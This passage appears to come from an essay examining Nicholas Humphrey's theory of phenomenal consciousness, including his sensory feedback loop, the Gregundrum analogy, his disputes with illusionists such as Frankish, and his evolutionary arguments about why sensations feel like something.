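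In a further test, Alan Cowey and Walsh stimulated V5 on the damaged side of the brain of the blindsight patient G.Y. He saw no flashes in his blind field, as expected if V5 needs V1 to complete the loop. In 2007, however, Juha Silvanto and colleagues stimulated V5 on both sides together, and G.Y. did see flashes in his blind field. Visual experience therefore does not require a loop with V1 on the same side. Humphrey could say that the intact V1 on the other side made the loop possible, but he would then have to allow that the loop can take a very indirect route.

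In April 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a large group of laboratories, published the most ambitious study so far of how long activity lasts during a conscious percept. It recorded from 256 people while they looked at clearly visible images, such as faces and letters, for different lengths of time. The experimenters used brain imaging, magnetic recordings from outside the head and, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull. They had agreed in advance with supporters of two rival theories on what each predicted:

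- Workspace theorists expected the frontal areas to respond briefly when an image appeared and again when it disappeared.
- Supporters of integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another, expected sustained activity and sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex for as long as the image was visible.

Activity in the occipital and lateral temporal cortex continued for about as long as the image was shown, but synchrony within the back of the cortex did not last. The frontal areas generally showed no second burst when the image disappeared, though the team found synchrony between frontal and early visual areas that depended on what the person was seeing. The results therefore did not fully match either theory's predictions.

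The sustained activity is what one would expect if Humphrey's loop ran throughout a sensation, and the synchrony between early visual and frontal areas resembles the connections he cites. But the eye keeps sending signals while an image stays on the screen, so visual activity would probably last as long as the image even without a loop. The missing synchrony counts mildly against the idea that areas at the back of the cortex sustain a percept by exciting one another. The experiment also could not compare seeing with not seeing, because people saw every image clearly.

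Humphrey, Lamme and Dehaene all expect recurrent activity, so even strong evidence for it would not favour Humphrey's theory over the other two. Experiments in this field often fail to distinguish between theories. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite an analysis by Yaron and colleagues in which only 15 per cent of experiments on theories of consciousness challenged a theory, and 7 per cent tested more than one.

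Humphrey's distinctive claim is that part of the loop evolved from a motor command. The returning signals that Lamme describes come from higher visual areas, and most neuroscientists think they carry information about context or attention, or predictions of what the lower areas should be detecting. Signals could do any of these things without having evolved from motor commands.

One piece of anatomy suits Humphrey better. Cells in a deep layer of the sensory cortex, including V1, send long fibres down to structures that control movement, such as the midbrain areas that direct the eyes. Murray Sherman and Ray Guillery pointed out that many of these fibres branch, with one branch going to the motor structures and another to the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. They proposed that the cortex receives copies of movement instructions as part of its ordinary sensory input. If this is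 correct, sensory areas issue commands that return to the cortex.

These commands are not private, though, because the other branch can still influence the muscles. The relayed copies also go mainly to higher areas, not to the map that issued them. To support Humphrey, researchers would need to find fibres like these that have lost their motor branch and lead back to their own map, and then show that silencing these fibres removes the sensation but not the person's ability to perceive.

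## Whether the theory makes phenomenal feel an illusion

Even if neuroscientists found a private sensory loop in the brain, they would still have to explain how its activity relates to the feel of a sensation. Humphrey says that the subject interprets the activity as having a felt quality such as redness. The activity may really have this quality and the subject notices it, or nothing may have it and the subject is under an illusion. In *Soul Dust* Humphrey called the felt quality an illusion, and he has since dropped the word but kept most of what he meant by it.

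### The impossible triangle

In 1958 the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, a mathematician, published a drawing of three straight bars that appear to join at right angles into a solid triangle. Each corner looks ordinary if we cover the other two. But no such object could exist, because a triangle's angles add up to 180° and three right angles add up to 270°.

Richard Gregory's wooden object, the Gregundrum, looks like this triangle from only one place. It has three bars of equal length, joined end to end at right angles. The first runs to the right, the second straight ahead and the third up, so the two ends of the structure are √3, or about 1.7, bar lengths apart. But if a viewer closes one eye and puts the other on the line through both ends, she sees them in the same place. The bars then seem to form a closed triangle, because her visual system assumes that things that meet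 in the image also meet in space.

Humphrey proposed that the brain contains something comparable:

| The wooden object | The brain, on Humphrey's account |
|---|---|
| The Gregundrum, an ungainly piece of wood | The ipsundrum, a pattern of activity in a sensory feedback loop |
| The viewpoint from which its ends line up | Introspection, the subject's own access to the activity |
| Every other viewpoint | The view of a neuroscientist measuring the activity |
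| The viewer, whose visual system joins the ends | Whatever in the brain interprets the activity |
| A solid triangle that could not exist | A redness or painfulness that no physical thing could have |

The comparison is attractive because it explains why a neuroscientist might never find redness in a brain. A carpenter would find no triangle in the Gregundrum even if he measured all of the wood, because the triangle exists only in the way the viewer represents the wood. Closer To Truth's *Frankish’s Illusionism* reports that Frankish accepts the comparison and holds that people can represent an impossible object, although nothing can actually have the properties they represent.

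The comparison fails in several places. Someone who suspects a trick can step to one side and see that the ends of the Gregundrum don't meet, but nobody can do this with a sensation. Frankish cites the philosopher Derk Pereboom, who points out that people can check what they see by moving or using instruments, but cannot check introspection in these ways. A woman looking at a red wall could watch a live scan of her own brain, but she would have two separate views, with no series of small steps leading from one to the other.

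Anyone can also show that the triangle is impossible by adding up its angles, but nobody has found a contradiction of this kind in redness. Humphrey can point out that nobody understands how a physical thing could have such a quality, but this might only reflect how little we know about brains.

Another difference is that the triangle misleads the viewer, while a sensation gives the subject true information, for example that red light is reaching her eyes and that it disturbs her. In *Not Disillusioned*, his reply to commentators, Frankish (2016) thinks that a misrepresentation can be informative too. If someone needs to pick out Gregundra from a pile of similar wooden objects, the best test is whether an object produces the illusion, because no simple description of shape would cover all Gregundra and nothing else. In the same way, redness might be a useful label for a varied collection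 of brain states that have little else in common.

### Holograms in the cockpit

Humphrey compares cognitive consciousness to a cockpit. The comparison leaves out feeling, because an autopilot could use the same instruments. To add phenomenal consciousness, he supposes that the instruments for the senses show the pilot holograms, which seem to stand in the space in front of her, instead of ordinary dial readings.

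A holographic plate of an apple carries a pattern of very fine lines that looks nothing like an apple, even under a microscope. In the right lighting, the plate sends out light much like the light a real apple would have reflected, and the viewer sees an apple where there is only air. She can move her head without losing the image. In this respect a hologram suits Humphrey's purpose better than the Gregundrum, because sensations are similarly stable. Attending to a pain in a different way may change it, but it does not reveal the brain activity behind it.

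An apple is a possible object, so a hologram of one does not explain why a sensation should seem to be something that no physical thing could be. The comparison also needs a pilot who is impressed by the image, because an autopilot could get the same reading from a hologram as from a dial without being impressed. It therefore works only if the pilot already has feelings, and feelings are what Humphrey is trying to explain.

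Dennett compared consciousness to the icons on a computer screen but, as Frankish explains, stressed that the brain has no internal display for a conscious user to look at. The same caution applies to Humphrey's comparison with holograms. For Dennett, the illusion shows up in people's judgements about their inner lives, and it arises because the brain's many unconscious systems have only limited access to one another.

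### From illusion to surrealism

In *Soul Dust*, Humphrey called phenomenal consciousness a "fiction of the impossible", a magic trick that the brain plays on itself. He thought the illusion had evolved for its benefits, so he did not consider it a defect in introspection. He also used it to explain why colours seem to be on objects. On his account, someone looking at a tomato first misreads her own brain activity as having a felt redness, and then projects this redness onto the tomato.

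The claim that phenomenal feel is an illusion gave Humphrey an answer to a difficulty John Searle raised in his 2006 review of *Seeing Red* in The New York Review of Books. Searle listed what Humphrey had put on the brain side of his equation between mind and brain, including command signals, privatization, internal loops, feedback and self-monitoring. An outside observer could describe all of these, and Searle argued that no number of such features would amount to an experience with a felt quality. But if experiences only seem to have felt qualities, the brain needs only to represent those qualities, not to have them. A brain state can represent redness without being red, just as the word "red" can when printed in black. If Humphrey gives up the illusion, he needs another answer to Searle.

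Some reviewers took the book's talk of illusion literally. Velmans (2011), in *Can Evolutionary Theory Explain the Existence of Consciousness?*, read Humphrey as saying that consciousness is an illusion the brain constructs to motivate its owner to stay alive. Galen Strawson, reviewing the book in *The Guardian* (2011), thought Humphrey began by agreeing with Dennett but later sounded like a realist about consciousness, because the advantages Humphrey claimed for it came from people's delight in it.

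When the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published Frankish's paper on illusionism, Humphrey contributed a commentary, *Redder than Red* (2016). He had helped to create the view that Frankish was giving a new name, but he said that "illusion" was bad politics because it invited people to ridicule the theory or ignore it. He had seen this happen to Dennett, whose critics joked that *Consciousness Explained* should have been called "Consciousness Explained Away".

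Humphrey also had a more philosophical objection to calling phenomenal feel an illusion. A sensation represents both a stimulus and how the subject feels about it. She may be wrong about the stimulus, but Humphrey thought that she could not be wrong about the feeling, because once a sensation represents her as feeling a certain way, she does feel that way, and the existence of the feel "becomes a fact". He proposed "phenomenal surrealism" instead. He borrowed an example from Picasso, who said that his sculpture of a goat was more like a goat than a real goat is. An artist can exaggerate an animal's features without being mistaken about the animal.

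Humphrey's later language does not settle the matter. In the abstract of his 2017 paper, he describes consciousness as partly "a fantasy, conjured up by the brain", and one of the meanings he gives for "invention" is a mental fabrication, "especially a falsehood". This wording is strange because he had objected to "illusion" a year earlier.

Marcinčinová (2024), in *Phenomenal Consciousness as an Evolutionary Invention*, quotes a passage from *Sentience* in which Humphrey says that feelings can have whatever properties evolution found suitable for describing the subject's state. He does not think we should dismiss these properties as "illusory", even if they turn out to be non-physical. Marcinčinová adds that Humphrey no longer accepts the comparison with the impossible object. But he has kept the word "ipsundrum", which makes sense only if one knows about the Gregundrum.

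Humphrey told The Jim Rutt Show that he had "lost faith" in the comparison because it implies that the subject is making a mistake. He now prefers to compare consciousness to a work of art, and thinks that feelings are metaphysically "perfectly real". But he also said that researchers should ask how the brain represents redness, not how it could instantiate it. When Rutt insisted that the sensation of red is real, Humphrey agreed, but warned him that philosophical realists might claim him as one of their own.

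His most recent statements are no easier to classify. Avvenire quotes an article in which he says that the nervous system comments continuously on its own activity, so a sensation is always a kind of self-portrait. The newspaper describes him as close to illusionism. Closer To Truth lists the summary he checked among "higher-order" theories, which explain consciousness by the mind's representation of its own states. Another page on the site, *Humphrey's Magical-Compelling User Illusion*, calls his theory "hard-core illusionism", but shows no sign that he checked it.

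### How far Humphrey disagrees with Frankish

Humphrey and Frankish have used so many labels that it is easier to compare their answers to three questions. Does anything have felt qualities? Is there a real state that people describe as having them? Does anyone misrepresent anything?

| Position | Felt qualities | The state | What goes wrong, if anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative realism | Brain states have them | Real | At most, people wrongly think that the qualities could not be physical |
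| Frankish | Nothing has them | Real | Introspection represents a complicated brain state as having a simple felt quality |
| Humphrey in 2011 | Nothing has them | Real (the ipsundrum) | The subject reads the ipsundrum as having impossible qualities |
| Humphrey since 2016 | The brain does not have them, but feelings are "perfectly real" | Real (the subject's response to a stimulus) | The sensation is not mistaken, but people draw false conclusions from it |

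Only Humphrey's later view is hard to place, mostly because of its answer to the first question. Frankish thought the 2016 commentary could be read in two ways. Humphrey might mean that sensations represent something real, the subject's evaluative response, but present it as a simple felt quality, which is a kind of fiction. A felt pain may affect the subject more than an accurate account of her neurons would, just as a performance of *King Lear* affects an audience more than sociological reports about parents and children. Illusionists can accept all of this. But Humphrey might instead mean that when the brain represents a response, it creates a new property, the feel itself, which the subject then has, and this would make him a realist.

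Frankish suspected that Humphrey was "still an illusionist at heart", because what Humphrey defends as real is the subject's relation to the stimulus. Philosophers who believe in felt qualities usually think a pain has its quality in itself, whatever it is related to. Humphrey's remark that the brain represents redness but does not instantiate it also supports Frankish's interpretation.

Amber Ross, another of the commentators, counts a view as illusionist if it says that someone's beliefs about her experience help to determine what the experience is like, because real things do not depend on what people believe about them. By this test Humphrey is an illusionist, since he says that the feel comes into existence with the representation of it. He could object that some real things do depend on how people represent them. A banknote, for example, is worth ten pounds because people treat it as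 worth ten pounds. But once we have described how people treat banknotes, there is nothing more about their value to explain. If feelings are real in this way, a description of how the subject represents her state and reacts to it leaves nothing out, which is also what illusionists say.

Humphrey is more convincing when he denies that sensations are mistakes. Many road maps show motorways in blue, and nobody thinks they misrepresent the colour of the tarmac. The felt quality of a sensation might similarly be a convenient way of marking how the subject is responding. Frankish largely agrees, since he separates the brain's simplified picture of its own activity from the person's judgement that she has inner qualities beyond physics. He allows that "caricature" may be a better word for the picture than "illusion", but he thinks the judgement is false. Humphrey does too, and told Rutt that the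 idea that we are more than matter is a "wonderful myth", and of course not right. This part of their dispute is about wording, and Marcinčinová also concludes that Humphrey's position need not contradict illusionism.

Humphrey and Frankish disagree about whether a person can be wrong about what she feels. Frankish thinks introspection might sometimes register an inner response that never occurred. Humphrey denied in 2016 that this could happen, but his theory suggests that it can, because the response and the reading of it are separate events, and one could go wrong without the other. For example, a patient who expects pain might cry out when the dentist's drill touches a numb tooth, then agree a moment later that she felt only vibration. Humphrey could say that she really was in pain for a moment, because only the reading matters. But he argued in 2016 that sensations are not illusory insofar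 as they represent the subject's actual relation to the stimulus. If the patient's brain never issued the command behind pain, her sensation misrepresents that relation.

Humphrey also disagrees with Dennett, who enthusiastically took up his idea of the impossible object. Dennett thought that consciousness comes in every possible degree, while Humphrey thinks it is either present or absent. If phenomenal feel depends on how a brain represents its own states, Dennett's view seems more natural, since a representation can be more or less detailed. Humphrey bases his view on the sudden onset of feedback loops. But he also says that phenomenal properties arise only when the subject interprets this activity, so he would have to show that interpretation starts just as suddenly.

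### Whether an illusion needs someone who already feels

In his review, Searle also argued briefly against illusionism in general. He wrote that nobody could dismiss consciousness as an illusion, since anyone who consciously has the illusion of being conscious is already conscious. Strawson put a similar argument to Humphrey directly in his review of *Soul Dust*, asking how anyone could have a genuine illusion of experiencing red without experiencing red in the course of having it.

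Searle's sentence is true only because it contains the word "consciously", since anyone who has an illusion consciously is conscious. Without that word, it would mean that anyone who has the illusion of being conscious is conscious. Illusionists deny this, because they think the illusion consists only in how the brain represents its own states. Searle would need another argument to show that a brain that represents itself in this way must feel something.

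Humphrey's triangle makes the objection harder to answer, because someone who sees the Gregundrum as a triangle has a visual experience, which seems real even though the triangle is not. If the subject of a sensation were like a person looking at the Gregundrum, she would need an experience with its own feel to misread the ipsundrum, and Humphrey would not have explained phenomenal feel. He therefore has to say that a brain can misread something without having an experience of it.

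This is plausible up to a point. Suppose a computer program reconstructs solid objects from photographs by working out each corner separately. Given a photograph of the Gregundrum, it might report three bars joined in a triangle. The program would make much the same mistake about the wood as a person, and few people would think it felt anything. But nobody would say its mistake resembles a toothache. The example shows that a system can misrepresent something without feeling, but not that misrepresentation could account for everything people mean by pain.

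The philosopher François Kammerer has tried to explain why illusionism seems absurd to so many people. As Frankish summarises it, his proposal is that people understand their own minds by means of an inborn theory. According to this theory, an illusion of something affects a person in the same way as a genuine experience of it, except that the thing is absent. This works well for a hallucinated dagger. Applied to a pain, it leads to trouble:

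1. Someone with an illusion of pain is affected in the same way as someone who is genuinely aware of a pain.
2. Anyone who is genuinely aware of a pain is in pain.
3. So someone with an illusion of pain is in pain.
4. But if it is an illusion, there is no pain.

Kammerer thinks the contradiction comes from the inborn theory of illusions. Illusionists can avoid it by giving "illusion" a technical meaning, such as a false representation that the brain reliably produces and that persists even when we know it is false. Frankish finds the proposal promising, but admits it would not show that illusionism is true. A realist can also reply that people know their pains directly, without representing them, so there is no representation that could be false.

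An opponent might insist that the illusion itself feels like something. Pereboom answers that this apparent feel is another illusion. Frankish points out that the series of illusions is not endless, because a mental state seems to have a feel only when the person introspects it, and nobody can introspect their own introspection for very many steps.

Dennett attacked the assumption that people cannot be wrong about how things seem to them. In "change blindness" experiments, a picture alternates with a copy in which something has a different colour, with a brief blank in between, and people can look for a long time without noticing the difference. Dennett asked whether a person's felt qualities change during that time. If they change with the picture, she has failed to notice changes in her own experience, and this might happen to her constantly. If they change only when she notices the change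 in the picture, they seem to depend on her judgements. A realist can accept that she missed changes in her experience and say that she experienced each colour correctly but did not compare them. This reply seems reasonable, but it gives up some of the authority over one's own experience that makes Searle's argument persuasive.

### Why sensations should seem magical

Strawson thinks there is no magic to explain. In his review he argues that people find it surprising that brains have experiences only because they assume they already know what matter is like in itself. Physics gives us equations about matter, but Strawson thinks we know more about its nature from having experiences, which he takes to be a form of matter. Humphrey considers views of this sort incoherent, and told Rutt that they are popular because they are romantic. A better reason for him to resist Strawson is that much brain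 activity seems to go on without any feeling. Even if experience is a form of matter, Strawson would still have to explain why only some brain activity feels like anything.

Other philosophers doubt that sensations seem strange. According to Frankish, Pete Mandik objects that few people outside philosophy departments think their experiences have inexplicable properties. To most people, coffee smells the way they would expect it to. If they are right about how their experiences seem to them, Humphrey has explained an illusion that few people have.

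Frankish replies with an analogy to the Monty Hall problem. A game show contestant chooses one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that does not hide it. Most people think switching to the remaining door makes no difference, although it raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three. Only people who know a little about probability can make this mistake, but they make it very reliably. Frankish thinks people who have grasped what a felt quality is supposed to be judge just as reliably that felt qualities pose a special problem.

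Humphrey cannot use this reply as it stands, because he believes that dogs and parrots have phenomenal consciousness, and parrots have not been taught about felt qualities. If the illusion requires some philosophy, parrots cannot have it, and if it does not, most people should find the smell of coffee astonishing without prompting. He could say that a parrot represents its sensations as having a special quality, but that only human beings conclude that they stand outside nature. He came close to this when he told Rutt that consciousness did not originally serve to lift its owners above reality, and that his evolutionary story needed some "clever footwork" at this point. But he would then have to explain what makes the quality special for the parrot, and he could no longer describe it as "magical".

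The philosopher Katalin Balog, a realist, questions where the idea of a felt quality comes from. People can imagine an impossible triangle because they have seen bars, corners and joins and can combine them in an impossible way. The idea of the redness of red seems to have no parts. If nothing has ever had this quality, it is hard to see how anyone got the idea of it.

Strawson makes a similar complaint about an alien scientist in *Soul Dust* who has no consciousness but works out that human beings must have it. He thinks she could no more form the idea of consciousness than someone who has never seen anything could know what it is like to experience colour. This is a version of his main objection, since illusionism requires a creature that can represent felt qualities without ever having had one, which he says is impossible.

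Frankish suspects that our ideas of felt qualities are more complicated than they seem. People with pain asymbolia, who recognise pain but do not mind it, may have a simpler idea of pain than other people, which would suggest that the usual idea includes a dislike that can be missing. Humphrey can add the information in a command to withdraw. But from this the subject learns only that something unwelcome is happening in a certain way at a certain place, which does not obviously include what red is like.

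The attractor would have to supply whatever is missing. If the subject cannot detect the full pattern of activity in the loop, this might explain why sensations are hard to describe, but other states are hard to describe too. Someone with a word on the tip of her tongue has a feeling that is hard to analyse and even slightly unpleasant, but it does not make her doubt that her brain could produce it. Humphrey would have to find a difference between this feeling and the taste of salt that explains why only the taste seems to be beyond physics.

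## What phenomenal feel is for

Humphrey thinks that phenomenal feel evolved because it was useful, so he has to explain what an animal gains when its sensations seem to have qualities such as redness. Fodor doubted that it gains anything, and asked what God could have had in mind when he made consciousness. In 1992 Searle illustrated this doubt with an imaginary case in which surgeons replace a woman's failing brain, piece by piece, with silicon chips. In one version, her behaviour never changes but her experience shrinks away. When a doctor holds up a red object, she hears her own voice say that she sees it, although she sees nothing.

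Fodor's point is that two animals that differed only in phenomenal feel would leave the same number of offspring. Searle wanted to show that behaviour and experience are different things, but he did not conclude that consciousness is useless. A device that does a job without feeling tells us little about how animals do the same job. Aircraft fly without flapping their wings, for example, but a pigeon has to flap to take off.

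Natural selection could favour phenomenal feel even if its benefit were small. According to a standard result in population genetics, a new gene variant that raises its carriers' reproductive success by 1 per cent has roughly a 2 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population. In a population of 10,000 breeding animals, a variant that doesn't affect success has a 1 in 20,000 chance. So a gene that made animals 1 per cent more successful by making sensations feel like something would be about 400 times as likely to spread as one that had no effect on what they did.

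### A change in what the animal values

Humphrey grants Fodor that feel gives an animal no new skill. In *Soul Dust* he proposed instead that it encourages the animal to do things that it could already do but would not otherwise have done. We can set out his argument like this:

1. Animals that try harder to stay alive leave, on average, more descendants.
2. How hard an animal tries depends partly on how much it values its own existence.
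3. An animal whose sensations have phenomenal feel seems to itself to be something remarkable, a self with experiences that nothing else in nature resembles.
4. The world seems enchanted to it as well, because it projects the qualities of its sensations onto the things around it.
5. Such an animal values its existence more, and so tries harder to preserve it.
6. If it credits others of its kind with similar selves, it understands them better and treats them with more regard. Human beings go further, and believe that they and other people have souls.
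7. Natural selection could therefore favour phenomenal feel, even if an animal without it could see, learn and plan just as well.

Humphrey's disagreement with Fodor is about the second step. Two animals with the same abilities can behave differently, just as two equally strong swimmers will if only one wants to reach the shore.

Humphrey claims that for a phenomenally conscious creature "simply being there is a cause for celebration", a line Caspar Melville quotes in a review excerpted in The Dish's *Living In Soul Land* (2011). Avvenire recalls that the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars similarly told Dennett that the qualities of conscious experience are what make life worth living. Humphrey bases a claim about survival on this idea.

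A realist could object that the animal's high opinion of itself is enough to explain its effort, since an animal without feel but with the same opinion would try just as hard. Humphrey has a good answer if he is an illusionist. On that view, having sensations with a feel consists in representing them as remarkable, so the animal supposedly without feel would lack nothing. The answer is weaker if feelings are "perfectly real" in some further sense, as he has seemed to say since 2016. Selection could then favour the representation without favouring whatever else there is to the feeling, and Fodor's question would arise again about that remainder.

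### The two senses of "invention"

Humphrey's 2017 paper connects this argument with two meanings of "invention". An invention can be a device developed for a practical purpose, such as the telephone, or something made up to please or persuade people, such as Father Christmas. In Humphrey's view, cognitive consciousness is an invention of the first kind, because it helps an animal make sense of itself and its surroundings. He describes phenomenal consciousness as an invention of the second kind, a fantasy that changes how its owner values existence.

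A made-up story can also be useful, as when a sugar pill relieves a headache because the patient believes it is a drug. But natural selection generally favours accurate beliefs, since an animal that is wrong about where the cliff edge is may fall to its death. In 2009 Dennett and the psychologist Ryan McKay looked for false beliefs that evolution might have favoured for their own sake, and the only strong candidates they found were people's flattering illusions about their own abilities and prospects. An animal's belief that it is more remarkable than it is would fit this category well, so Humphrey's proposal is of a kind that even sceptics about useful false beliefs take seriously. However, McKay and Dennett's evidence came from humans, who can form opinions about themselves, and it is unclear whether a mouse can.

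### Qualiaphilia

Humphrey said on The Jim Rutt Show that animals are not born with a complete sense of self but have to build one out of experience, which he compared to charging a battery. He therefore expects conscious animals to seek out sensations that do nothing to help them find food or avoid danger. He calls this drive qualiaphilia, the love of qualia, and uses it to look for sentience in other species. His examples include children's exploratory games and masturbation. One might add listening to music, eating chillies, or spinning round until one is dizzy. He thinks the drive has a second purpose in humans, because people who have had many kinds of experience are better able to imagine what others are going through.

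In his 1992 book, Humphrey quoted Byron's view that people live above all for sensation, because it makes them aware of existing, "even though in pain". An experiment by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, published in 2014, suggests there is some truth in this. They left people alone in a bare room for 15 minutes with nothing to do but think or press a button that gave them an electric shock. Everyone had already tried the shock, and the researchers counted only people who had said they would pay to avoid another. Even so, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women gave themselves at least one.

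Most things people do for the sake of sensation are also pleasant or informative, so pleasure and curiosity can explain them without any drive to build a self. The shocks are a better example for Humphrey because they were neither pleasant nor informative. But the volunteers may just have been bored, and a person can want relief from boredom without wanting to strengthen her sense of self. To support his explanation, Humphrey would need evidence that people who go without sensation come to feel less like themselves, or value their lives less, and seek more sensation for that reason.

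### H.D.

Humphrey cites the case of H.D., a woman who regained some sight and found little in it. She had lost her sight when she was about three, and surgeons operated on her eyes when she was 27. Humphrey became involved because he hoped she might recover her vision as the monkey Helen had. Carol Ackroyd, Humphrey and the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington published a study of her in 1974. H.D. learned to find her way about by sight and to point at things, but she recognised very little of what she saw, and seeing gave her no pleasure. She had expected a great deal from it and was bitterly disappointed. She eventually put her dark glasses back on and returned to living as a blind woman.

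Humphrey suspects that her visual cortex, after more than twenty years without use, could no longer give her visual sensations. She would then have had something like blindsight everywhere she looked, and it did not seem worth having. He told New Philosopher that blindsight in general lacks the "significance or the richness" of ordinary vision. D.B.'s behavior fits this, since he did not use information from his blind field until Weiskrantz pressed him to guess.

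But sight that does feel like something can also disappoint. S.B., whom Richard Gregory and Jean Wallace studied, was blind from infancy until surgeons restored his sight at 52. He enjoyed bright colours and could soon read capital letters, which he had learned by touch at school. But he found the world drab, was upset by flaking paint, and became depressed. Some evenings he didn't bother to switch on the light. Seeing was hard work for him, and he had lost the standing of a capable blind man. H.D.'s sight was poorer, so she had at least as much reason to give up.

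Even if Humphrey is right about H.D., he needs another premise to get from her case to the fifth step of his argument. She still had touch, hearing, taste and smell, with all their usual feel. Her decision shows how much she valued seeing, but very little about how much she valued being alive.

### When experience seems unreal

A better test would be someone who loses the feel of every sensation but keeps their abilities. Depersonalization comes closest. People with this condition feel detached from their own bodies and thoughts, as if watching themselves from outside, and often say that colours look flat or that the world seems to be behind glass. They know that nothing has really changed. Most can still hold a conversation and do a job, though some find it harder to concentrate.

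Humphrey's argument implies that such people should value their lives less, and many do say that life has lost its meaning. However, their ordinary emotions are dulled as well. In 2002 Mauricio Sierra and colleagues measured how much patients sweated when they looked at unpleasant pictures, a standard sign of emotional arousal. The patients reacted less than healthy people, although they responded to a sudden clap at least as quickly. If someone no longer feels much fear or pleasure, that is enough to explain why life seems pointless, without appealing to a lost sense of mystery. Patients also commonly brood over whether they exist and what consciousness is, so a person can be intensely aware of her own strangeness without delighting in it.

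Cotard's syndrome, in which people believe they are dead or that parts of them do not exist, is more extreme. In 1880 the French neurologist Jules Cotard described a woman who said she had no brain, nerves or stomach, and so did not need to eat. She starved to death. One would expect this if a sense of self supports the will to live. But severe depression usually accompanies the syndrome, and depression alone can stop a person from eating.

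To separate the two explanations, we would need people whose pleasures and fears are normal but whose sensations no longer seem mysterious to them. Illusionist philosophers may not be such people. Dennett argued for decades that there is nothing magical about experience, and he plainly enjoyed life, including sailing and making cider. But Humphrey can reply that Dennett had changed only his opinion. The Gregundrum still looks like a solid triangle to people who know how it works, and Dennett's sensations may still have seemed as remarkable to him as other people's do to them.

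### Pleasure and fear without mystery

An animal may not need to find itself remarkable to try hard to live. A salmon swims up rapids to spawn, and a hooked trout fights until it is exhausted. Humphrey believes that fish have no phenomenal experience, so he must accept that they make these efforts without it.

Evolution also has simpler ways to make an animal try harder. In the 1990s Richard Palmiter's laboratory bred mice whose nerve cells could not make dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in motivation and movement. After a few weeks the mice stopped feeding, and they starved with food beside them unless researchers gave them a drug that replaced the dopamine. They still preferred sugar water to plain water, so they had not simply stopped liking food. How hard a mouse tries evidently depends on signals that selection could strengthen directly, so making its sensations seem magical looks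 like a roundabout way to achieve the same result.

Humphrey's best reply is perhaps that ordinary motives are too specific. Hunger ends after a meal, and fear ends when the hawk leaves. An animal that values its existence as such has a reason to keep going when nothing attracts or threatens it, or when everything in the present is painful. This could matter a lot to a creature that lives for decades and makes plans. The reply works well for human beings and possibly for apes, but it is less convincing for an animal that lives for a year or two and does not seem to think about its life as a whole.

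The capacity to regard one's own existence as precious also makes it possible to find it unbearable. Humphrey has written about suicide, and he told Rutt that for human beings "it's all too easy" to opt out of life. Suicide does not refute the argument, because selection requires only that the benefit outweigh the harm on average, but anyone measuring the benefit would have to count the harm too.

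### What a mouse would gain

Humphrey himself raised the hardest question in the interview with Rutt. If consciousness makes human beings think they are special, what does it do for chimpanzees, dogs or mice? He conceded that it "didn't originally have that role". Popular accounts of his work sometimes miss this problem. Korn Ferry's *I've Been Told I'm Serving The Devil* (2014), for example, introduces his subject as something humans have "alone among land animals", although Humphrey attributes phenomenal consciousness to mammals and birds.

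It is normal for a trait's function to change as it evolves. Feathers evolved in dinosaurs that could not fly, probably for warmth or display, and birds later used them for flight. But biologists can say what feathers did first, and the first function of phenomenal feel is harder to find in Humphrey's account. He has offered two suggestions. He told Rutt that warm blood freed animals from many of the limits set by their surroundings and gave them a new sense of their own importance. In New Philosopher, he said that phenomenal consciousness evolved because of the demands of social life, and that animals have a use for a phenomenal self only when they need to think of themselves as persons.

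The second suggestion continues his early work on introspection as a guide to other minds. According to *What Is It Like To Be Conscious?*, Standpoint's review of *Soul Dust*, he became well known for this work in the 1980s. The suggestion is that an animal that knows what pain is like can better guess what another animal in pain will do.

Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested something close to this in 2006 with twelve people who had never been able to feel pain. These people judged pain in somebody's face about as well as anyone else. But when they watched a video of an injury without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they tended to underestimate how much it hurt. Having felt pain therefore seems to help people understand the pain of others, but mainly when they have few other cues. The study also cannot separate the feel of pain from its other effects, because the participants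 lacked the whole reaction.

A social function also fits some species badly. Orangutans live mostly alone, and Rutt asked Humphrey why they are so clever. Humphrey guessed that people had carried orphaned orangutans to Borneo and Sumatra by boat, and that the orphans never recovered the social life of their mainland ancestors. Genetic evidence rules this out, because the two islands' orangutan populations separated hundreds of thousands of years before modern humans arrived. Hamsters and hedgehogs are even more solitary. Humphrey could say that their ancestors were sociable, or that a mother and her young have enough social life between them, but a mother hedgehog has little need to think of herself as a person.

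Only part of Humphrey's original argument then applies to the mouse. Its sensations might matter more to it because they have a feel, and it might therefore put more effort into staying alive. The enchanted world and the sense of standing outside nature would have come later, in animals able to reflect on what they felt. This position is consistent, but extra effort to stay alive is the benefit that stronger pleasures and fears could most easily produce without phenomenal feel.

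### The soul as a human invention

Prospect's 2007 review of *Seeing Red* described the soul as an illusion that nature had produced because it was adaptive. According to the review, Humphrey quotes an email near the start of the book from Joe King, a severely disabled man of 20. King was afraid that his body "might be all I have", and asked whether consciousness could survive the death of the brain. Humphrey used the email to show how much consciousness matters to people, and gave an evolutionary explanation, writing that it matters "because its function is to matter".

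By 2026 Humphrey credited the soul mostly to culture. In *Shpikja e shpirtit*, the Albanian translation of his Aeon essay "The Invention of the Soul", he continues Anatole France's story of the monk who baptises penguins. God, embarrassed, calls a council of churchmen to decide whether the birds must now have souls, and they compromise on small ones. Humphrey then partly defends Descartes, who thought that animals were machines and that God had added a soul to the human machine. He agrees that human beings have something extra, but says that human culture added it, not God or genetic selection. Real penguins are birds, so on his theory they would have phenomenal selves but no souls.

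By "soul" Humphrey means the conscious self as its owner and other people understand it. It seems to leave the body in dreams and does not appear to age, so people can reasonably hope that it will outlive the body. He compares it to a passport. The first page of a British passport asks foreign officials, in the monarch's name, to let the holder pass freely. A community likewise vouches for each member's spiritual standing, in the name of a saviour or of the ancestors. The passport's page of personal details corresponds to the holder's own sensations. Nobody else tastes a sardine or feels a bee sting in quite the same way, and a person who wakes to birdsong and the smell of coffee can tell that she is still herself.

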